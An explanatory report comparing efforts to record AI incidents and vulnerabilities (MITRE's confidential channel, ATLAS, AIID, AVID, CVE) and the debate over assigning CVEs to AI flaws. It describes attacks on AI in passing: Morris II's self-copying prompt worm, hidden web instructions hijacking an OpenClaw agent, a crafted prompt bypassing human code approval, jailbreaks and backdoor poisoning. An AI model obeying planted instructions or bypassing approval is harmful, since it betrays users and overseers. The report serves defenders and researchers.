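# MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense and other efforts to record AI incidents and vulnerabilities

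## What is MITRE's AI incident sharing, and what are the other efforts for?

AI Incident Sharing is a channel for organisations to report attacks on AI systems, and accidents involving them, without making the details public. MITRE, an American not-for-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, announced it on 2 October 2024. Anyone may submit a report. MITRE removes identifying details and passes the data to a restricted group of organisations, which can then learn what is going wrong in other organisations' AI systems.

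Several older efforts cover related topics. They mostly record different kinds of thing, so despite their similar names, most are not rival versions of one database. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and human editors review what goes into it. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public catalogue of flaws in models, datasets and AI systems. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, or OWASP list, ranks security risks in software built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a much larger programme that gives each publicly disclosed software vulnerability a unique identifier. ATLAS, also from MITRE, is a public knowledge base of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with mitigations and case studies.

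### Events, flaws, vulnerabilities, risks and techniques

The ShadowRay case illustrates the vocabulary. Ray is open-source software for running AI workloads across many machines. In late 2023 its developers dealt with several newly discovered vulnerabilities. Security scans missed one of them, a missing authorisation check in the interface that accepts jobs, because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Over seven months unknown attackers used the missing check to run their own jobs on other people's clusters, steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost to users at almost $1 billion, and slides by Liaghati and Baker (2024), also from MITRE, put it at over $1 billion, so the figure is best read as a rough estimate.

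The thefts were an incident, an event that caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The missing check in Ray is a vulnerability, a condition in a specific product that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Its identifier is CVE-2023-48022. Leaving out authorisation checks is a weakness, a general type of error that can produce vulnerabilities in many products. MITRE catalogues weaknesses in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Getting in through an interface left open to the internet is a technique, a method that attackers use, described independently of any one product or event.

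"Flaw" is the broadest term, covering any condition that lets an AI system break a safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 2025 AVID entry about a model that rates the sentiment of text. The model gave biased ratings to a neutral sentence about where a film was shot, depending on the country named. No attacker was involved, but the bias would be a problem for a company screening reviews with that model.

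Some sources use these terms differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys AI reporting systems and proposes a shared form, defines flaws and incidents in much the same way but uses "vulnerability" for any set of conditions that may lead to an incident. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), AIID's editors count alleged harms and near harms as incidents, not only harms that certainly occurred. Incident counts from different sources are therefore not directly comparable.

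Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange class AVID as a source on vulnerabilities, AIID as a source on incidents and ATLAS as a source on attackers' behaviour. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposal for recording failures of AI agents, similarly distinguishes ATLAS and OWASP's work on agents, which organise techniques and risks, from incident repositories, which collect disclosed events. ATLAS is a partial exception because its case studies describe events, though it includes them as evidence for the techniques.

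| Effort | Operator | What one entry describes | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Sharing | MITRE | An incident, with identifying details removed | Organisations in a trusted group |
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | An event in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did | Researchers, and developers trying to avoid a repeat |
| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | A flaw in a model, dataset or AI system | Auditors and developers |
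| CVE | MITRE, for the US government | A vulnerability in a named product | Security teams and software suppliers |
| OWASP list | OWASP GenAI Security Project | A class of risk | Developers building on language models |
| ATLAS | MITRE | A technique | Security analysts and AI developers |

One problem can appear in several of these collections without anyone having duplicated work. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, is a class of risk in the OWASP list. ATLAS lists it as a technique with direct, indirect and triggered variants. Liaghati and Baker noted that the CWE's editors added it as an example under command injection, a much older weakness. A vulnerability to it in a particular product may also have a CVE identifier. Developers need the class to decide what to test for, and administrators need the product and version to decide what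 to patch.

### MITRE's separate roles

MITRE is named in three of the six rows, under different arrangements. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (the Center) is a MITRE research programme funded by its members, which are companies and non-profits, not governments. "Threat-informed" means planning defences around what attackers are known to do. Members propose ideas and choose which projects to join, and the Center publishes the results free of charge. The Center counted 52 projects in six years and more than 50 members and data contributors in its *2025 Impact Report*.

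Secure AI is one of those projects. *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* (Sundar, 2024) announced that the Center had launched it on 11 June 2024 to strengthen ATLAS. ATLAS takes its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour in ordinary computer networks. The ATLAS team was already working on protected or anonymised reporting before Secure AI began (MITRE, 2023). The Center brought member companies, their money and their staff to ATLAS and to the work on incident sharing, both of which were already under way.

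Sixteen organisations supported the first phase, including the banks Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered, the hospital operator HCA Healthcare, the security firms CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, and Microsoft and Intel. The 2025 phase had 17 members and was the largest project in the Center's history. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the partners listed in 2024 or those the Center thanked in May 2026. The project draws mostly on organisations that deploy AI or defend networks, so it is better placed to learn about attacks on AI in use than about what goes wrong inside the companies that train the largest models.

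CVE is a different matter altogether. MITRE operates it on behalf of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, and the whole point of the list is that it is public. MITRE staff do move between the two worlds. Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, planned work with the CVE and CWE groups on AI, with the aim of making reports of AI vulnerabilities verifiable and reproducible. But MITRE's descriptions of AI Incident Sharing include no step that turns a report into a CVE entry, and a person who has found a vulnerability should not assume that telling one tells the other. (MITRE has also worked on something called the AI Risk Database, a tool for finding vulnerabilities in public AI models. It is not AVID.)

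### How a report moves through the channel

People submit reports through a public website, which went up in September 2024, shortly before the formal launch. MITRE (2024) invited anyone to submit, and defined the scope as attacks or accidents involving AI-enabled systems. Including accidents is notable for a project run by a security research centre, since most security reporting is built around an adversary. Liaghati and Baker also asked organisations to try out the system with their successful red-team exercises, which are attacks staged by friendly testers, so the intake is broader than incidents in the strict sense.

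MITRE asks the submitter about the affected AI artifacts (such as a model or dataset), the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the organisation detected the incident. The detection question may be the most useful to other defenders, because a company can copy a detection method even when its own systems are very different from the victim's. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, Christina Liaghati, who leads ATLAS, said MITRE had kept the number of required fields low to encourage reports. However, Longpre and colleagues later counted more required fields on MITRE's form than on most of the forms they surveyed.

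The answers go into a structure based on STIX 2.1, a standard format that security software uses to exchange information about threats. A STIX file, or bundle, holds typed objects, such as an attacker, a vulnerability or a method of attack, and the links between them. A security team can load a bundle straight into the tools it already runs, whereas a person would have to read a free-text account first. Software can also search many bundles for, say, every case in which attackers poisoned training data. The Secure AI team expressed the ATLAS matrix in the same format, so in principle a program can match an incident report to the techniques in the matrix.

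Submitters share the incident with MITRE under a data sharing agreement, and MITRE stores it in a protected database. MITRE can then anonymise the data for the trusted community. Colter and colleagues described the product as "appropriately sanitized and technically focused", but the launch documents do not say which details MITRE removes or who checks the result. This matters because an unusual attack on an unusual system can identify its victim even without the name. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting forms, and MITRE's is among those that do not allow anonymous reporters. An organisation therefore has to trust MITRE with its identity, although confidentiality protects it from its peers, its customers and the press.

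When someone submits a report, MITRE considers their organisation for membership of the community that receives the data. IT Brew's reporter described this as exchanging a report for membership, but MITRE promised only consideration, and its launch announcement gave no criteria for admission. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a breach, including reputational damage, which Liaghati addressed, but the chance to learn from other companies' experience gives them a reason to report. It is less clear what the arrangement offers companies that have had no incidents yet and want to prevent them.

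The last stage is analysis across many reports. MITRE wanted to show trends in dashboards and use them to estimate risks "at scale". The dashboard in Liaghati and Baker's slides was a mock-up labelled "notional".

MITRE compared the channel with two of its other programmes, CVE and Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a database that pools safety information to find and prevent aviation hazards. ASIAS is the closer match because it depends on airlines giving sensitive data to a party they trust, which looks for patterns that no single airline could see, whereas CVE publishes what it records. The comparison is slightly too favourable to the AI channel, though. Airlines fly a small number of aircraft types, with standard instruments recording every flight, under one regulator in each country. Companies using AI have little of that in common, and two reports of a misbehaving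 chatbot may share hardly any fields that mean the same thing.

### Restricted reports and public case studies

ATLAS also publishes case studies, which anyone can read, unlike the reports in the restricted channel. MITRE labels each case study an incident (a malicious attack) or an exercise (a demonstration by researchers or a red team). ShadowRay is an incident, and so is a fraud against the Shanghai tax authority. Two people bought photographs of strangers on the black market, turned them into crude videos of moving heads, and used a modified phone to feed the videos to a facial recognition system. They then used the accounts they had opened this way to issue false invoices and stole $77 million. Morris II is an exercise in which researchers built a worm that spreads between AI email assistants by making each one copy the malicious prompt into its replies.

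The mixture suits ATLAS's purpose, because defenders want to know about a workable technique before criminals start using it. But it also means that the number of case studies doesn't show how often attackers succeed.

MITRE can quickly turn public material into published case studies. On 9 February 2026, it published an investigation of four cases, dated between 25 January and 3 February, involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight (MITRE, 2026). In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the internet and took credentials from a configuration file. In another, researchers uploaded a poisoned add-on and pushed its download count past 4,000 within an hour. A third involved a malicious link that could take over the user's machine in one click (CVE-2026-25253). In the fourth, researchers at HiddenLayer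 used a web page with hidden instructions to put the agent under an attacker's remote control. MITRE called these incidents, but all four came from security researchers, and most are closer to demonstrations of vulnerabilities than to events that harmed somebody. MITRE drew seven new techniques from the four cases.

### What the project had delivered by May 2026

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported the results of Secure AI on 6 May 2026, at the end of a phase of the project. They credited it with adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS. ATLAS had moved to monthly releases, and users could now filter techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones. The project had also helped to produce a first Rapid Response Report, probably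 the OpenClaw investigation, and to start a toolkit that companies can use to rehearse attacks such as prompt injection against their own chatbots.

These are solid additions to a public reference work, but they reveal very little about the confidential channel. Speeding up AI Incident Sharing was one of the four aims Sundar set out for 2025, yet Cunningham and Dotter did not mention the channel by name or say how many incidents had been shared. MITRE does not appear to have published that number anywhere, or the size of the trusted community. The portal's current status is not public either, though MITRE was still directing people to it in February 2026, at the end of the OpenClaw report. There is good reason to keep the reports' contents confidential, but publishing a total would expose nobody, and without one outsiders can't tell how much the exchange is used, if at all.

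Some specialists were still asking for this kind of channel in 2026. At a May workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University compared AI incident documentation with practice in aviation and cybersecurity. Her recommendations, as NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) summarised them, included developing confidential submission systems. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, proposed a dedicated organisation for sharing AI security information, along with ways to share incidents among trusted peers without exposing proprietary details. MITRE had launched something similar in 2024. The two proposals don't prove that MITRE's channel has failed, but they suggest it wasn't yet working at the scale MITRE had hoped for.

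## How do the AI Incident Database and AVID differ from MITRE's approach?

The two public databases are much easier to measure than MITRE's channel. AIID held 6,173 reports on 14 May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at NIST's workshop that month. Sean McGregor is executive director of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs AIID. A report is usually a news article, and AIID groups all the articles about one event under a single incident number. In March 2026 it had 5,499 processed reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident, according to Krawczyk and colleagues.

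### How AIID works

AIID began in 2018 as a spreadsheet, and its founders had trouble deciding what to call its entries. McGregor recalled that they considered "accidents", which leaves out deliberate harm; "vulnerabilities" and "hazards", which are not events; and "crashes", which is too specific. They settled on "incidents", which covers both a deepfake scam and a self-driving car crash.

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Human editors review it and match it to an existing incident or open a new one. People and software then classify the incident, and it appears on a public website, where anyone can download the whole database. Each incident has a title, a description, a date, and the names of the system, its alleged deployer and the people it harmed or nearly harmed. The editors work mainly from news articles rather than their own investigations, so the deployer's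 role is alleged, not established. Companies can add a response.

More detailed classifications, such as the type of harm or the technical cause, are optional. Krawczyk and colleagues found that they were filled in inconsistently, so a search of AIID by attacker's intent, for example, will miss cases.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats incident counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because many cases go unreported. But a rising count doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. McGregor gave the example of self-driving cars, which are getting safer per mile while the number on the roads grows.

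### What AVID records

AVID's entries describe what is wrong with a model or system, whether or not the press has reported it. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes it from AIID by level of detail, since an AVID entry should let someone reproduce a problem in a particular model or dataset. The FAQ distinguishes AVID from ATLAS by scope, since ATLAS covers deliberate attacks, whereas AVID also covers unintentional failures, such as demographic bias in a dataset or a model that is oversensitive to small changes in its input.

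AVID records both "vulnerabilities", which are recurring ways of failing, and "reports", which each document one occurrence with evidence. The first vulnerability on the list is gender bias in BERT, an early language model from Google, and separate reports give results from different tests for that bias. AVID has likened this structure to AIID's incidents and reports, though an AVID report often resembles a lab result more than a news story. AVID also uses "vulnerability" much more loosely than security specialists do. "Flaw" would be more accurate, since gender bias may give an attacker nothing to exploit.

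AVID has four types of report, listed here from least to most quantitative. An "issue" is based on one or a few examples, an "advisory" on several incidents, and a "measurement" on data and a metric. A "detection" is a measurement that counts as critical under a threshold or statistical test.

AVID's own taxonomy sorts entries in two ways. The effect view, meant for auditors, has three domains: security (such as data poisoning), ethics (such as toxic output) and performance (such as loss of accuracy). The lifecycle view, meant for developers, places the problem at one of six stages, from understanding the business need to deployment. Since a rebuild in early 2026, users have also been able to sort entries by ATLAS technique, by a standard severity score or by a scheme of their own.

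AVID stayed small for years. Majumdar announced 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports in *Introducing AVID v0.1*. The organisers added 27 vulnerabilities numbered for 2023 and none for later years. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 visible vulnerabilities and 10 visible reports for their March 2026 paper.

That count was soon out of date. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announced 277 new reports with the rebuild, and by late March the 2026 numbering in AVID's *Database* had reached 709. Much of this growth comes from automated tests. Garak, a tool that sends a model batches of hostile prompts, produced 88 reports dated 16 March on a single model, LFM2-24B-A2B. The first 58 reports of the year restate vulnerabilities that already had CVE identifiers. These reports may help a developer choose a model, but their total isn't comparable with AIID's 1,366 incidents, because one scan can add dozens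 of entries even if nobody was harmed.

The rebuild also narrowed AVID's scope to general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, agents and the tools for building them. AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities for now because, according to Majumdar, the field has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

Some of AVID's older vulnerabilities very probably came from MITRE. The first 16 for 2023 seem to have the titles of ATLAS case studies. One is a "camera hijack attack" on facial recognition, apparently the Shanghai tax fraud. Another, VirusTotal Poisoning, has the same title as a case study in PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS. The next eight vulnerabilities are the kind of cases AIID collects, such as a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray. So in its early days, AVID was partly other people's cases sorted under its own taxonomy. Its software can now import ATLAS case studies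 directly.

### The Tay chatbot in three collections

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Tay learned from its conversations, and users had sent it abusive messages. The AIID, ATLAS and AVID records of the incident are quite different.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* lists Twitter users as the harmed parties and Microsoft as the alleged developer and deployer. It gathers 28 reports, mostly press coverage, along with Microsoft's apology and a Wikipedia article added to the timeline under 2020. Because a single event can attract this much coverage, AIID's report count partly measures press attention. One classification, made by software, marks the incident as "unintentional". This fairly describes Microsoft's part in it, but a researcher who used that field to find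 deliberate attacks would miss one of the best-known examples.

The ATLAS case study, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, presents the chatbot Tay as the victim of a coordinated attack by users of 4chan, an anonymous message board. It divides the attack into four steps and matches them to techniques, the information a security team needs to check whether its own chatbot could be attacked the same way. It doesn't link to a CVE entry, and its summary includes much less about the public reaction than AIID does.

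AVID's entry on Tay, AVID-2022-V013, combines the two perspectives. AVID tags it as "ingest poisoning", a security problem in which attackers corrupt a system's incoming data, and also as toxicity and unfairness between groups. All of this falls at the deployment stage, which doesn't fit well with Krawczyk and colleagues' description of AVID as limited to the development phase. The entry lacks the reproducible evidence that is supposed to set AVID apart. None of the reports AVID lists for 2022 to 2025 concerns Tay, and nobody can rerun the test because Microsoft withdrew the chatbot a decade ago.

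Tay failed in public, so outsiders could reconstruct much of what happened. A confidential report from Microsoft might have added how its staff noticed the change and which safeguards they had already tried, details that would be useful to other companies running chatbots.

### What the forms ask for

Longpre and colleagues compared the reporting forms field by field. They consulted MITRE's and AVID's forms on 20 July 2025 and AIID's on 12 September 2025.

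| | MITRE | AIID | AVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields in total | 53 | 19 | 13 to 19 |
| Required fields | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Kinds of information requested | 19 | 9 | 11 |
| Reporter can stay anonymous | No | Yes | No |
| Process for sharing reports with other organisations | Yes | No | No |
| Route to public disclosure | No | Yes | Yes |

MITRE's form was the longest of the 12 in the survey, and only CISA's had more required fields. MITRE requires 15 of its 53 fields, which is about twice as many as AIID requires but a smaller share of the form. Liaghati may have been thinking of that share when she told IT Brew that MITRE had kept required fields few. The form may also have grown since she spoke.

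The approaches differ partly because AIID derives some of its information after submission, when its editors can go back to the published articles, while MITRE often has no article to consult and must ask the submitter. Longpre and colleagues write that more detail lets the recipient act faster, but a longer form puts people off. Majumdar reported that almost all of AVID's early submitters had struggled with its form, though it is far shorter than MITRE's. AVID addresses this with an AI tool that drafts a report from a web address. MITRE could not easily do the same for incidents that nobody has written about.

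The anonymity row covers whether people can report without anyone learning who they are. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) distinguishes this from confidential reporting, in which the recipient knows who the reporter is and keeps it secret. MITRE's channel is confidential, because MITRE knows who submitted a report but anonymises the data it passes on. AIID can accept anonymous submissions because its editors can usually judge the article without knowing who sent it.

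The "no" under sharing means that Longpre and colleagues found no process at AIID or AVID for sending a report to the affected supplier or coordinating its disclosure, although anyone can read both databases.

### Confidential or public?

The case for confidentiality is that companies know things about their failures that they would never publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which can show broad trends but is often not enough to identify a cause. Its example is a model that picked up a bias because of the instructions given to the people rating its answers. A journalist couldn't discover that cause, but the developer could look up the instructions.

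However, outsiders can't check or study MITRE's private collection. Researchers at MIT have reclassified AIID's incidents under their own taxonomies, as *The Agent Incident Registry* describes, because those records are public. Even members of MITRE's trusted community receive anonymised data, so they can't easily go back to the victim with questions. Neither a public nor a private collection shows how common incidents are. NASA warns that reports to its confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) cannot show total frequency or even a stable trend, and the same caution applies to any collection that depends on people volunteering information.

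McGregor argued in his May talk that the choice depends on the type of incident. Companies need to catalogue accidents and malfunctions to improve their products, but the same records can become evidence in a product liability claim, so he called data on accidents "politically challenging". He thought security was technically and bureaucratically hard but "commercially simpler", because companies already collaborate on it. His rough count of existing organisations fits this, with about 19 centres in which companies share security warnings and about 7 bodies that deal with AI or algorithmic incidents. In his view, misuse can also be a security incident, as when a hosted model answers a request that its guardrails should have blocked.

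Research on other industries supports the first half of the argument. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical fields in the US and found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law protected the report from use in court. Some firms keep fewer records because they expect a lawsuit.

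The second half is less convincing. Several US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. So companies also hide security incidents when customers have lost something and might complain or sue. McGregor's claim is probably true of attack techniques and warnings, and much less true of breaches with identifiable victims. Wei and Heim's study is only an indirect test, however, because it excludes attacks on AI systems.

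They also note that publishing details of a security vulnerability can help attackers, whereas sharing safety hazards widely is critical to learning from them. By that reasoning, reports of attacks should go to a restricted group and reports of accidents to a public database, but companies have most reason to hide accidents. MITRE accepts reports of both. Its data sharing agreement may reassure a company that has been attacked, but a contract does not normally stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its records of an accident.

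Confidentiality alone doesn't guarantee reports, either. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, and Wei and Heim attribute its success to several factors: NASA does not regulate airlines, it removes identifying details, the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone, and the regulator involved the industry early in the design. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Like NASA, MITRE has no power to punish, but AI developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, so the railway result is at least as relevant as the aviation one.

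Public databases have a similar problem with participation. Most of AIID's top contributors in 2024 came from civil society, and Wei and Heim conclude that such databases lack industry support and often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents. They think this can be avoided. A US directory of dam safety incidents draws on federal programmes, professional bodies and dam engineers, who also helped write its reporting guidelines.

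One way round the trade-off is for a public authority to check information that the public cannot see. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggested a mandatory repository under federal oversight, whose staff could investigate first-hand reports. It also recommended a confidential channel for whistleblowers and engineers. MITRE's channel does not accept anonymous reports, so it is a poor fit for an engineer acting without their employer's approval. McGregor noted that governments have a direct interest in accident data because they use so much AI themselves. Wei and Heim would probably advise keeping Turri's two proposals separate, because a system that can lead to fines deters voluntary reports.

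## When does a flaw in an AI system get a CVE identifier?

CVE is more selective than AIID, AVID or MITRE's channel. A flaw in an AI system gets an identifier only if it counts as a vulnerability in a particular product. That usually includes bugs in the software around a model but not jailbreaks of the model itself. Specialists disagree about many cases in between.

### From discovery to a published record

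Someone who finds a vulnerability normally begins with coordinated disclosure, telling the supplier privately so that a fix can be ready before publication. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign identifiers within a defined scope, then decides whether the finding qualifies. There were more than 530 CNAs in August 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), and many are suppliers that handle their own products. The CNA whose scope fits best has a time-limited right of first refusal, according to notes from a CVE Program (2024) workshop. If no CNA covers the product, a CNA of last resort takes the case.

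Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA decides separately whether a finding is a vulnerability and which identifier or identifiers to assign. The programme's glossary, which VulDB's *Vulnerability* quotes, says a vulnerability must involve one or more exploitable weaknesses in a product. Exploiting them must also harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security specialists traditionally protect.

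Researchers often expect an identifier within 72 hours of reporting a problem. The CVE Board (2026), which oversees the programme, explained in January that the 72 hours start only once a CNA has decided that the problem is a vulnerability. A supplier's CNA decides first, but its decision isn't always final. In the case the Board was discussing, the supplier's CNA had decided that the problem wasn't a vulnerability, but a second CNA agreed with the researcher, raised a dispute with MITRE and eventually published the record itself.

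The published record lists the product and the affected versions, describes the vulnerability and links to the evidence. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that these records don't indicate what to fix first, and another speaker called CVE a naming programme. Many records include a severity score, but the score is the same for every user of the product, whether or not attackers can reach their copy.

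### Four kinds of flaw

CVE applies the same test to flaws in AI systems as to other flaws. The 2024 workshop notes describe the assignment of identifiers as "technology-neutral" and open to any technology, including cloud and AI. The hard part is usually deciding which product, if any, is at fault.

Unsafe loading of a model file is the easy case. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file, so an attacker can hide malicious code in an ordinary-looking model. The harm comes from the loading software, whose developers can fix it or switch to a safer format. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* would assign any identifier here to the framework, the software that loads and runs the model, and nobody seems to dispute this.

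Prompt injection in an application can also qualify for a CVE identifier. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2026-78379, which Amazon's Strands Agents Tools received in August 2026 because a crafted prompt could bypass human approval of code and then run Python on the agent's host. Both records list the fixed versions. The fixes changed what the applications allowed and presumably left the underlying models just as vulnerable to planted instructions.

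Other prompt injections don't qualify. In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller describes early criteria from the CVE AI Working Group, a body of AI and vulnerability specialists. An injection that only gets past a detector would generally not receive an identifier, but one that exposes personal data, for example, could. Keller also cites seven problems in ChatGPT that might leak personal data as examples of flaws that typically don't receive an identifier. At least some of these would seem to qualify under the proposed criteria, so practice may be lagging behind them.

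A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer tried to prevent. A jailbreak that produces only a forbidden answer would not normally get a CVE identifier, because it is hard to say whose confidentiality, integrity or availability has suffered, and there may be no corrected version to recommend. In NVIDIA's view, the model has applied its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit the hostile query. If the same prompt makes an agent delete files, the case looks much more like the one at Amazon.

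Deliberately poisoned models are the hardest case. An attacker adds malicious samples to the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until its input contains a hidden trigger. NVIDIA allows an exception here because the compromised model is a specific file that people can identify and stop using. It says such models "may warrant CVE-level tracking", though it would often prefer checks on where data and models came from. Someone would still have to show that the backdoor exists, and proving what caused a model's behaviour can be impossible.

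### NVIDIA and its critics

For any suggested CVE entry about a model, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA's answer to both questions is almost always no. An attacker with unrestricted access can copy nearly any model's behaviour, test whether a record was in its training data or craft inputs that it misclassifies. Users could not act on an entry that reported one of these weaknesses in a single model.

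It compares these attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field such as a search box. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for passing the commands on. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping identifiers off them, but its rule still allows identifiers for some of the company's other software. Keller notes that NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs models, has had ordinary CVE entries and patches.

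The SQL comparison supports NVIDIA's position less than it seems to. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes a 2024 rule on products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. Developers can use a database securely by keeping commands separate from users' data, but a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, and developers have no equally dependable way to separate them. If that means nobody can safely give a model untrusted text, the rule seems to imply one identifier for the shared problem rather than one for each application. NVIDIA could reply that an application containing an insecure model can still be secure if the model has no access to anything worth stealing. That reply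 works for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but it is less convincing for an agent that must read someone's email to be useful.

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, start from much the same facts and conclude that AI security needs its own reporting system. (The second author is AIID's Sean McGregor.) They agree that the main attacks work on almost any model, so recording that a given model is susceptible has little point. They would record which attacks people carry out, and how, because testers cannot try every possible malicious input and need to know which ones matter.

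Bieringer and colleagues also think coordinated disclosure doesn't work when there is no fix to wait for. They propose a "disclosure dataset" instead, in which organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches, so that everyone can use them in the next round of hardening. Reproducing an attack may also require a model or training data that the owner won't share, in which case they suggest demonstrating the same root cause on a public model. For instance, if a string makes a private model repeat its training data, other developers could check whether their own models do the same. They admit that this approach fails if the reporter has misidentified the cause.

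The severity of a flaw also depends on how the system is used. An attack that makes a vision system confuse red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car but trivial at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. A report therefore has to describe the application as well as the model, which is more than a CVE record usually needs. The paper recommends that an independent third party oversee such reporting and guide the organisations involved.

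In 2024, Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a broader scheme, coordinated flaw disclosure, which would cover flaws unrelated to security, such as bias. Developers would state a model's intended use and limits in an extended model card, a document describing the model, and people could report behaviour that didn't match the card. An independent panel would settle disagreements, whereas in CVE the supplier's own CNA often makes the first ruling.

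Neither NVIDIA nor its critics want thousands of CVE entries saying that a model can be jailbroken, but they disagree about what should happen to the model flaws that CVE excludes. NVIDIA would leave them mainly to application developers, who can restrict access, filter outputs and watch for suspicious queries. Its critics want someone to receive each report, pass on what others can learn from it and work out who is responsible. The critics have the stronger argument when many applications use the same model, because otherwise each developer has to discover the same problem alone. But Bieringer and colleagues go too far when they say that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail". The GitLab and Amazon entries show that CVE can handle prompt injection when the application has a boundary to enforce and a version to fix.

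### The working group's playbook

The CVE programme has been trying to write guidance on when to assign identifiers to AI flaws since 2024. After discussions at a vulnerability conference, the CVE Board (2024) decided in June to propose a temporary group on AI. Keller dates the group's formation to August. By December, one member was pressing for limits on AI assignments. The CVE Board's December 2024 notes record the worry that outside organisations might otherwise define CVE's scope.

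The working group surveyed its members on when they would assign an identifier, and the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Board's January 2025 notes. The Board's May 2025 notes show that a draft was circulating by then, along with a plan to tag AI-related records. The group also compiled a sample of existing AI-related entries to share with the people responsible for CWE and for severity scoring, according to the Board's June 2025 minutes.

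On 1 October 2025 the group presented its draft playbook for organisations releasing products that contain AI, which concentrated on unsafe model loading and prompt injection. According to the CVE Board's October 2025 minutes, the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. Board members asked for a more precise distinction between a vulnerability and a weakness or an exploit, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The CVE programme does not appear to have published it in either form since. Until it does, each CNA has to use its own judgement in applying the general rules to AI.

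### What CVE contains and what suppliers accept

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) estimates how many CVE identifiers concern AI. Maugeri used several AI agents, some of which checked the others' work, to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% of the entries, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Around two thirds of those (1.05% of the total) were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, such as bugs in the software used to build and run models. The other 0.52%, fewer than 700 entries, involved attacks on AI itself, and these began to increase in 2024.

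These figures fit the view that CVE mostly covers the software around models. They don't show that attacks on models are rare, because attacks that CNAs consider out of scope get no entry. Classifier errors would also account for nearly all of the smaller category if the system wrongly put one in 200 ordinary entries there. Searching by weakness gives a much lower figure. In late 2026, CIRCL listed only 29 entries under the CWE category for prompt injection. That is probably an undercount, since CWE added the category only recently and a CNA can choose a different one.

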